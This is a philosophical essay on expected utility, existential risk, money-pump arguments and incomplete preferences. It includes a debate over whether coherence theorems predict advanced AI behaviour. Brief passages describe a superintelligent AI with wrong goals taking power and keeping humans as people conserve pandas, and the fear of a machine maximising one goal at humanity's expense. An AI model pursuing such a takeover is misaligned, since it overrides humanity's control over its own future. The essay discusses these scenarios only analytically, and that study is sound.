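# Expected utility, existential risk, and whether human survival is what matters

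## What do expected utility and existential risk mean?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in philosophy and economics of how to choose rationally when the outcome is uncertain. A person gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the largest sum. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of the good future it could have had. Philosophers who write about existential risks often weigh them by expected utility. To do that, they have to assign numbers to whole futures, which means deciding how much better it is for humanity to live well than to merely survive.

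In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates the rule with two charities. One is certain to save a single life, while the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so if every life counts the same, a donor who follows the rule gives to it, even though the money will very probably achieve nothing.

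### Outcomes and utilities

In the usual set-up, an act is something a person can do and a state is a fact outside her control. Together they determine an outcome, which is what she cares about for its own sake. The description of an outcome has to include everything that affects how good it is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), drinking lemonade in hot weather and drinking it in cold weather are two outcomes, because the weather changes what the drink is worth. When human extinction is at stake, what matters may include events millions of years away, so an outcome has to be a complete way the world might go. For example, governments signing an arms treaty next year is only part of an outcome. The full outcome might be a history in which they sign it, keep it for a century and then break it, with everything that follows.

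A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the person does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

Utilities must show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She would most like to stay dry with her hands free, next to stay dry with an umbrella, and least to get wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an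 expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to use gambles to measure the distances between outcomes on a person's preference scale. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4, and both scales represent the same preferences. We can choose the zero and the size of the unit freely, much as we can on a thermometer, so an outcome has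 a utility only relative to other outcomes.

The same procedure works for futures. Suppose humanity could soon go extinct, survive under a despotism it can never escape, or flourish. Suppose also that someone is indifferent between permanent despotism for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of flourishing and a 90% chance of extinction. If we set extinction at 0 and flourishing at 100, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, so despotism is also worth 10 to her. For someone who thinks permanent despotism is worse than extinction, its value is negative. If she is indifferent between certain extinction and a gamble with a one-in-six chance of flourishing and a five-in-six chance of despotism, despotism is worth −20 to her.

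Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill measure the value of futures this way in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. They use "eutopia" to mean a future close to the best achievable. They count eutopia as more than twice as good as some other future if a coin toss between eutopia and early extinction is better than having the other future for sure.

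### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

All of this assumes that the person judges gambles by their expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to do without the assumption. They began with bare preferences among lotteries and looked for conditions on those preferences from which expected utility would follow. They needed four, which decision theorists call axioms:

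- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then swapping A for B as one prize in a lottery, with the rest of the lottery unchanged, never makes the lottery worse in her eyes.

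Continuity is more demanding than it seems. It implies that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability and however good the other outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many people who feel they would accept no chance of death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, at a tiny risk of a fatal accident. Someone who would not accept any probability of human extinction, for any gain, violates continuity.

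Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The three futures illustrate the main idea of the proof. By continuity, each outcome is as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. By independence, she can substitute that lottery for the outcome wherever the outcome is a prize. After enough substitutions, every option becomes a simple lottery between flourishing and extinction, and she prefers whichever option gives the higher chance of flourishing. That chance, on a scale from 0 to 100, is the option's expected utility.

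Each axiom has critics, and independence and completeness draw the most criticism. Even someone who accepts all four learns nothing from them about what to value, because they constrain only how her preferences relate to one another. She may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, or her child's life over her own. She may even rank human extinction above everything and still maximise expected utility, as long as her preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms.

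### Two policies

Suppose a government must choose between two policies, and the person who put despotism at 10 is advising it. Policy X makes survival almost certain, but only through a permanent despotism. Survival is less likely under Policy Y, and if humanity does survive, despotism and flourishing are equally likely.

| | Extinction (utility 0) | Despotism (utility 10) | Flourishing (utility 100) | Chance of survival | Expected utility |
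|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1% | 99% | 0% | 99% | 9.9 |
| Policy Y | 10% | 45% | 45% | 90% | 49.5 |

An adviser who ranks policies by the chance of survival chooses X, but the adviser with these utilities chooses Y. The totals mean that she values X as much as a gamble between flourishing and extinction with a 9.9% chance of flourishing, and Y as much as the same kind of gamble with a 49.5% chance.

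Both advisers accept expected utility theory, but they assign different values to despotism. Someone who cares only about survival can put extinction at 0 and both of the other futures at 100, and she then maximises expected utility by choosing X. If extinction is 0 and flourishing is 100, X has the higher expected utility only if despotism is worth more than about 83. Someone who rates despotism that highly would refuse to exchange it for a five-in-six chance of flourishing and a one-in-six chance of extinction. Few people who imagine an endless despotism are likely to rate it so highly, so the case for Y holds even if people disagree considerably about the exact figure, though it would fail if the despotism were mild enough.

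If extinction counts as zero, a policy's expected utility is the chance of survival multiplied by the average value of the future if humanity survives. That is 0.99 × 10 for X and 0.9 × 55 for Y. MacAskill draws a similar distinction between Surviving and Flourishing in Forethought's *Better Futures*, but by Surviving he means avoiding a near-total loss of value, which is a stricter test than keeping some humans alive.

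### Existential catastrophe and extinction

MacAskill's stricter test follows how specialists use the word "existential". In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe happens when such an outcome occurs, and under the second half of the definition it need not involve extinction.

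An existential catastrophe does not have to involve human extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives several examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. An oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds a case in which a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas.

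Human extinction is also not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, and extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. In Greaves's view, early extinction need not be a catastrophe either. *Homo sapiens* might evolve into a different species, or genetically altered descendants or artificial intelligences might replace it. From an impartial point of view, this need not be a disaster if the successors share the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. How far to accept that last claim is disputed, but Bostrom's definition leaves room for it because it covers intelligent life that began on Earth rather than humans specifically.

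Under the wider definition, a permanent despotism worth 10 out of a possible 100 plausibly counts as an existential catastrophe, because losing nine tenths of the future's possible value is a drastic loss. If it does, X is certain to lead to an existential catastrophe, while Y has a 45% chance of avoiding one. An adviser who followed Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would then choose Y, as the expected-utility maximiser does.

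Calling something an existential catastrophe involves judging how good various futures would be. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She acknowledges that this benchmark works only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt that it is, for instance because they give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

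### Ranking outcomes and choosing among gambles

People can agree on how to rank outcomes but disagree on how to choose when each option might lead to several outcomes, or the reverse. An axiology is a view on how to rank outcomes. It covers whether despotism is better than extinction, by how much, and whether a future with more happy people in it is better for that reason. Expected utility theory is one answer to the question of how to choose.

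In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew shows that a view about how good outcomes are doesn't settle how to choose between risky options. He assumes that the goodness of a world is its total human pleasure minus pain, but replaces expected utility with a risk-sensitive rule. Someone who follows such a rule may prefer a modest amount of good for certain to a 50% chance of 100 units, even though the gamble has the higher expectation. She could value extinction, despotism and flourishing at 0, 10 and 100 and still choose policy X because it has a smaller chance of extinction. With these values, though, she would have to give the worst case a lot of extra weight.

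The two questions are harder to separate when the utilities themselves come from gambles. Suppose despotism would contain a tenth as much happiness as flourishing, but someone demands a 30% chance of flourishing before she will give up certain despotism. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method then gives despotism a utility of 30 for her. She may think that additional happiness matters less once there is plenty of it, as Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an additional ducat matters less to a rich man than to a pauper. Or she may value every unit of happiness equally and dislike risk. Her answer to this one gamble fits both explanations, so separating the two questions requires a way to measure how good a future is without using gambles.

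Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences satisfy their axioms, an observer can construct a utility function that describes those preferences, even if she has never heard of utility. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition want no more than this, since by a preference they mean a pattern in what someone chooses. Most philosophers mean a judgement about which option is better, which explains the choice. Neither view implies that anything like the function exists in her head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics of the theory have stressed this point, because the same preferences also fit a description on which she breaks the laws of probability and does not maximise expected utility.

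A person can instead use a utility function as a goal. For Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians, that goal was pleasure or happiness, which is what they meant by utility. The adviser who compared X with Y also used a utility function this way, though a more modest one. She turned a single judgement about a simple gamble into the number 10, then used it to calculate the answer to a harder choice. That is sensible if she trusts her judgement about the simple gamble more than her first reaction to the two policies. But the number deserves no more trust than the judgement it came from. If she sees the result and cannot bring herself to give up nine percentage points of survival probability, the axioms require her to revise either her choice or her 10, but they don't determine which.

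## Can a person coherently maximise one utility function over whole outcomes?

An adviser whose choice between two policies conflicts with her own utilities could accept the conflict. The usual objection is that someone who breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can end up paying for things she already has, even if she knows every offer in advance. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump.

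### Money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers B to C because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. She starts with A, and her dean charges her $20 for each swap.

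| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. A person's preferences among futures that differ in freedom and population could form the same kind of cycle if she puts freedom first when the populations are close but lets a big enough difference in population override freedom.

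She can escape this version by planning ahead. Suppose she knows the dean will make exactly three offers. She would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she pays $20 for C and stops there, with a contract she likes better than the one she started with.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She reasons backwards. She would accept C at the end, so turning down B means getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. So if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with B, and she prefers A to B even when A costs her $20. This time her foresight leads her to pay, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

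Deans like this are rare, but Gustafsson doesn't think that matters. He argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which offers she happens to get, so preferences that would make her knowingly pay for nothing in some possible situation are defective even if that situation never arises. He isn't claiming that people with circular preferences tend to go broke.

He argues for independence in a similar way. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Her preferences violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each.

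Now suppose she owns the one-in-three chance of $3 million, and it works in two stages. She rolls a die, gets nothing on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise tosses a coin for the $3 million. An exploiter tells her that if she reaches the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million instead. She knows she would accept, so if she does nothing now, she really has a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the gamble she owns. The exploiter offers to go away for $100, and she pays if her preference is worth that much to her. She is then $100 poorer than if she had refused both offers, however the die and the coin land.

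She might reply that she would resolve to turn down the $1 million and stick to it. Gustafsson answers that she will still prefer the million when she reaches the coin toss, so sticking to the plan means acting against her preference at that moment. If the resolution changes what she prefers, she avoids the problem only by giving up the preferences that caused it.

### Coherent decisions and consistent utilities

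Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to a hospital. An administrator called Robert has $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $10,000 training nurses in hygiene and save 100 lives, $100,000 on a dialysis machine and save three, or $1 million on a liver transplant and save one. If he pays for the transplant but not the dialysis machine, he could save more lives for less money by doing the reverse. If he saves as many lives as he can, an observer can find a price, say $500,000 a life, such that he takes every option that costs less per life, unless it exceeds his remaining budget, and rejects every option that costs more. Robert may never have thought of putting a price on a life, and may find the idea repellent.

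Yudkowsky then drops the assumption that there is only one thing to count. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. She has lost three apples and gained nothing. No relative value of apples and oranges justifies all three trades. Yudkowsky calls her course of action a dominated strategy, because another available strategy (here, not trading) does better in some respect and worse in none. He concludes that if people avoid dominated strategies, we can describe them as giving consistent utilities to everything they want. He adds probabilities by a similar argument, and presents the results as part of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility.

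The hospital case also applies to existential risk. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on vaccines to cut the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, but declines to spend $1 billion on asteroid defence that would cut it by the same amount. If extinction risk is all it cares about here, this is a mistake, because it could have bought the same reduction and had $9 billion left to reduce the risk further. Looking for a consistent exchange rate between money and risk is a good way to find such mistakes.

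But Robert and Alice both have a definite view about every swap they face. Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker against someone who has no view about some pairs of options.

### Options that a person cannot compare

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, considers a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the album's owner prefers neither. If she were indifferent, as most people are between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as anyone would take $11 over $10. But she may well still prefer neither after the dollar is added. In that case she has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

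Gaps in people's preferences seem especially likely when they compare whole futures. Someone might be unable to rank a future in which humanity lives on Earth for a million years, much as it does now, against one in which its descendants settle other stars and have little in common with us. Making one of these futures slightly happier wouldn't help her decide.

She prefers the egg with a dollar (A-plus) to the egg alone (A), and can't compare the album (B) with either. She starts with A-plus. Someone offers B for it, and she may accept, because she doesn't prefer A-plus to B. He then offers A for B, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A and has lost a dollar for nothing.

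Unlike the academic with the circular preferences, she didn't have to accept. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by remembering the options she has turned down and never choosing anything she likes less than one of them. She has already turned down A-plus, so she refuses A and keeps the album. She loses nothing by refusing, because she doesn't prefer A to the album.

Thornley shows that this rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees the offers and reasons backwards from them. Suppose the rule forbids her to take X because she earlier turned down something better, W, and the only alternative left is Y, which she likes even less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than W, so everything still available to her is worse than W. She would have foreseen this and taken W when she had the chance.

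Governments could use the rule too. An agency might drop a well-funded asteroid survey in favour of a vaccine programme that it can't compare with it, then two years later drop the vaccine programme for a smaller asteroid survey. Each decision is defensible by itself, but together they leave the agency with a worse survey than it started with.

Gustafsson agrees that the egg-and-album trades don't force anyone to lose money, so he builds a pump that he thinks does. She owns the egg, and an exploiter tells her in advance that he will make up to four offers:

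1. She can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the dealings.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to do the same.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses that as well, she can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she can't compare the egg with the album less $1. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album less $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that she should take the album at the third offer as a precaution. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. So refusing the first offer could leave her with the egg less $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. She therefore pays the $1 as a precaution, even though she could have kept the egg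 for free.

Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. If she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and if she has refused the album, she won't pay a dollar for it. She can turn down the first offer knowing that she will finish with all her money and either the egg or the album.

The dispute is therefore about whether her past choices should affect what she does now. Gustafsson says they shouldn't, because an option she turned down earlier is no longer available, and only what she can still get should guide her. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required sticking to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from a plan when one has no preference either way.

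He may be right that nothing requires her to follow the rule, but she doesn't need a requirement. Following it keeps her preferences from costing her money, and she never has to act against any of them. The academic with circular preferences can't avoid the loss this way, because at some point she would have to refuse a contract she prefers.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley's title refers to a claim that had circulated among AI safety researchers for about fifteen years, that coherence theorems show any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The researchers used this claim to predict how advanced AI would behave. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation, and neither does Leonard Savage's later one. Dutch book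 arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only how strongly people believe things, not what they prefer. The complete class theorem does connect dominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Gustafsson's money pumps come closer to what the researchers wanted, but they depend on assumptions people can reasonably reject, such as the one about sunk costs, so they aren't theorems. The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails.

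Rejecting completeness removes only part of the case for expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of transitivity and independence assume completeness, so anyone who rejects it can resist those too. But his money pumps against circular preferences, and against preferences like those of the woman with the die and the coin, don't assume it, so someone with incomplete preferences still has good reason to avoid both.

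John Wentworth once argued that there was nothing wrong with an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, and so never trades. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Refusing every trade can leave an agent worse off. If the egg's owner won't swap it for the album, she can't accept a later offer of the egg plus a dollar in return for the album.

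In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen replies that the fault is in the policy of never trading. Under Petersen's own rule, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still open to it, and chooses any that wasn't worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule is never forced into a sure loss, and never ends up with one by choosing between options it can't compare. The result also holds under uncertainty, given suitable assumptions about how the agent plans.

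One worry is that such an agent ends up with complete preferences in practice, because each choice rules out others later. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will finish, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. A comment on Petersen's post objects that the agent's preferences still become complete, only all at the first step. That seems right as a description of behaviour after the first step, but it doesn't undermine Petersen's main result that both plans were acceptable at the start and neither leads to a sure loss.

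Most of the mathematics of expected utility also holds without completeness. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Robert Nau shows that if we remove completeness from a standard set of axioms, a person's preferences can be represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one. She prefers one option to another when it is better according to every expected utility in the set, and leaves the two unranked when some favour one option and some the other.

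### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the separate difficulty that expected utility theory may not rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, for any history of behaviour, we can give the agent a utility function that ranks that history above every other. The academic who paid the dean $60 would then count as maximising her utility if she most wanted to pay him $20 three times.

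Shah concluded that describing something as a utility maximiser doesn't tell us that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. A person can use the axioms to find inconsistency in her own choices only after she has settled which differences between outcomes matter.

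In an example from Gustafsson, someone would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if her only options are mountaineering and staying at home, she would go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Her preferences look circular unless we treat staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome as different outcomes.

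If an agent could treat any two outcomes as different whenever she liked, she could defend any pattern of choices as consistent. Gustafsson lets her distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is rational to care about being a coward, but irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one has fallen for a money pump. This makes the argument for expected utility depend on a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the axioms were supposed to leave open.

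This matters for existential risk because a complete history of the world includes how humanity survived as well as the fact that it did. Someone can reasonably prefer a future in which people survived by keeping their agreements to an otherwise identical one in which they survived by committing a massacre. But she should be more suspicious of herself if she needs a new distinction every time two of her choices conflict.

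### What people actually prefer

The best-known evidence that people break independence comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Picture a lottery with 100 tickets, of which you will draw one at random. There are four versions of the prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
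| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 makes them certain of a million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. If nothing has a utility of 0, preferring L1 means that

U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.89 × U($1m)

and so 0.11 × U($1m) is greater than 0.10 × U($5m). Preferring L4 to L3 means exactly the opposite. The table shows why. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so only the first eleven tickets could make a difference. On those eleven, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4.

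Gustafsson has a money pump for this pattern too. Suppose a coin toss will give someone L3 if it lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Overall she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. After the toss, she would pay, say, $200 to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. But a coin toss between L4 and L1 gives the same overall chances, so she can foresee paying $200 without improving them. She therefore accepts an offer to pay $100 now and make no swaps later, even though she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

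Some people with Allais's preferences say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply getting nothing. If the regret is part of the outcome, L2 contains something worse than $0 and their preferences are consistent. Others dislike the risk itself, and some philosophers defend theories of rational choice that permit this. Someone with the same pattern of preferences about extinction might sacrifice much more to reduce the risk from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%, though both changes reduce it by one percentage point.

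There is also evidence that people resist comparing some values. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from 2000 in which psychologists told people about a hospital administrator who had to choose between a $1 million liver transplant for a five-year-old and other uses of the money. Most of them were angry with him for even considering the question. Their anger doesn't show that the comparison is impossible, since the money might have saved other children. Economists have begun to look for incomplete preferences in ordinary choices too. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Arie Beresteanu and Luca Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, and shows how aggregate choice data can, under the right conditions, reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. It applies the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

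Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, such as happiness, freedom and knowledge, and that none of them explains the worth of the others. Many add that nobody can trade these values at a fixed rate. That could mean the rate varies with circumstances. People may give up a lot of comfort for a little more freedom when they have almost no freedom, but much less comfort when they already have plenty of freedom. A utility function can easily represent this, because it assigns numbers to whole outcomes and need not give each value a constant weight.

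It could also mean that no quantity of one value makes up for any loss of another. Someone who feels this way about extinction violates continuity. Gustafsson shows that she would pay some fixed amount to remove a risk of extinction, however small, so an exploiter could take her money in return for almost nothing. Gustafsson admits that this falls just short of a true money pump, because the payment does slightly reduce the risk. A more practical problem is that nearly everything she does might slightly alter the probability of extinction, and these effects would then decide every choice she made.

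Or the pluralist may mean that there is sometimes no answer to how much freedom is worth a given amount of happiness. This is the most plausible reading when the two are closely balanced, and it means the pluralist's preferences have a gap. A pluralist with such gaps can still compare some futures, and can be sure, for example, that a free and happy world is better than a miserable despotism.

### Can anyone compute the function?

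In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen argued that a realistic utility function is physically impossible to compute. He begins with a buyer who might care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and who thinks of more criteria the longer she considers it. Even if she stops at 24, she has no number for how elegant the product is, and doesn't know whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. The criteria may not even add up simply, since how much one matters may depend on the others.

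Heylighen's second step concerns the number of outcomes. Real decisions depend on many variables that affect one another, so nobody can assess them one at a time. Just 300 yes-or-no variables have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical computer could work through them all, so he concludes that nobody can specify a complete utility function, and that any simple measure used instead will leave out constraints that turn out to matter. He uses the argument against the fear that a superintelligent machine would maximise a single goal at humanity's expense.

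Heylighen is surely right that no one could write out a list of all possible futures with a number beside each, but a function doesn't have to be a list. Gustafsson compares a person's preferences to a calculator, which uses a small program to work out each sum as needed instead of storing every answer. On his view, having complete preferences means being disposed to rank any two options if one were to compare them. This answers the worry about storage, but a person ranking two policies by their effects on the far future still has too many effects to trace.

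A better reply is that maximising expected utility can be a standard for judging choices without being a procedure for making them. In chess, the best move is the one that leads to the best result against perfect play. Nobody can calculate that move in most positions, and a player who tried would run out of time. Yet the standard explains why giving away a queen for nothing is usually a mistake, and why players who search further ahead usually choose better. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

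The reply is limited because a standard helps only if people can sometimes tell which of two options comes closer to meeting it. Chess players can tell because they finish thousands of games and learn which positions tend to win. Nobody has watched thousands of civilisations survive or die out, so an adviser has far less reason to trust her judgement about which policies lead to good futures.

Heylighen prefers the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that pursuing a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, as a body does with its temperature and blood sugar. This goal can still be written as a utility function that assigns 1 to outcomes in which everything stays within its limits and 0 to the rest. The procedure is very different, though, because a body doesn't need to predict everything that might happen to it. It can react when its temperature starts to rise. For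 most decisions, this is a much better method than calculating expected utilities. It works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the error. People can still watch for warning signs, but at some point they have to judge a risk before seeing how it turns out.

### Using expected utility for a few large choices

The set of outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be very small. If someone's preferences over gambles among extinction, permanent despotism and flourishing satisfy the axioms, she can use a utility function for those three outcomes even if she has no settled view about others. But she has to group a vast number of possible histories under these three headings and judge how good the histories under each heading are on average.

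That judgement will be rough, but it may not have to be exact. In the choice between policies X and Y, Y is better unless despotism is worth more than about 83 out of 100. If the adviser can't put a single figure on despotism but is sure it is worth no more than 40, every utility function she takes seriously favours Y, so she doesn't need an exact figure to choose.

She can test the probabilities in the same way. Suppose despotism is worth 40, the least favourable figure for Y that she accepts, and she doubts that flourishing is as likely as despotism if humanity survives under Y. Policy X gives a 99% chance of survival, so its expected value is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. Policy Y gives a 90% chance, so if f is the chance of flourishing given survival, its expected value is 0.9 × (40 + 60f), which is greater than 39.6 whenever f is above about 7%. She can therefore prefer Y without believing that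 the two outcomes are equally likely, as long as she believes that the chance of flourishing is comfortably above 7%, that Y's chance of extinction is about 10%, and that despotism is less than half as good as flourishing.

Brian Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives a reason to set out the beliefs this way. In his theory, a person's preference is indeterminate when her confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes of the decision. One way to choose then is to rely only on the beliefs she holds with enough confidence. When extinction is at stake, few beliefs will qualify, and a precise probability probably won't. A belief that the chance of flourishing is well over 7% is more likely to qualify.

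Some choices are less clear. If the adviser thinks a mild despotism might be worth anything from 60 to 95, some of her utility functions favour Y and others favour X. She can think harder about what life under that despotism would be like, or look for a third policy. If neither helps, expected utility doesn't determine which policy she should choose, and she may choose either. But if she chooses Y, she shouldn't later exchange it for a version of X with a higher risk of extinction and no compensating benefit.

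## How does maximising utility differ from success in evolution?

Expected utility theory doesn't tell a person what to value. Evolutionary success is a different measure from utility, and the fact that every living thing's ancestors survived and reproduced doesn't show that surviving and spreading is what life is for. A type of animal can spread even if its members get little of what they want, and people can get what they want without leaving descendants. Evolutionary success also depends on whether a whole population faces a risk together, which someone counting expected lives can ignore.

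### Fitness records what spread

Fitness is the rate at which an organism, a gene or a type leaves copies in later generations. Suppose a moth population starts with equal numbers of dark and pale moths, and in each generation a dark moth leaves 1.1 descendants on average while a pale one leaves 1, perhaps because birds see pale moths more easily. After 50 generations there are about 117 dark moths for every pale one. When biologists say that natural selection favoured the dark moths, they mean only that dark moths left more descendants. Nobody preferred dark moths, and no moth had to want more descendants.

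A utility function ranks even outcomes that never happen. Someone who spends her life trying to end malaria and fails still wanted to end it. In evolution, by contrast, a type that leaves no descendants has a fitness of zero, however hard its members tried to leave some.

Freestone argues that if anything in nature counts as a goal, it is self-perpetuation, since whatever fails to keep itself going can't pursue anything else for long. That makes survival a precondition of other goals rather than a goal itself, just as breathing is necessary for playing the piano but isn't the purpose of it. Freestone also accepts that self-perpetuation isn't a true purpose, because natural selection can't look ahead. Predators often eat so much prey that their own numbers collapse, and a parasite can become so virulent that it dies out along with its hosts.

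### Adaptations and proxies

Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and had more children. Their descendants still like sugar and fat, though ice cream is now cheap and overeating makes many of them ill. In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Yudkowsky uses this example to explain a principle he takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Organisms carry out adaptations, traits that spread because they helped earlier carriers to reproduce, rather than working out what would maximise their fitness. Yudkowsky says that someone whose deliberate goal was to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she was starving.

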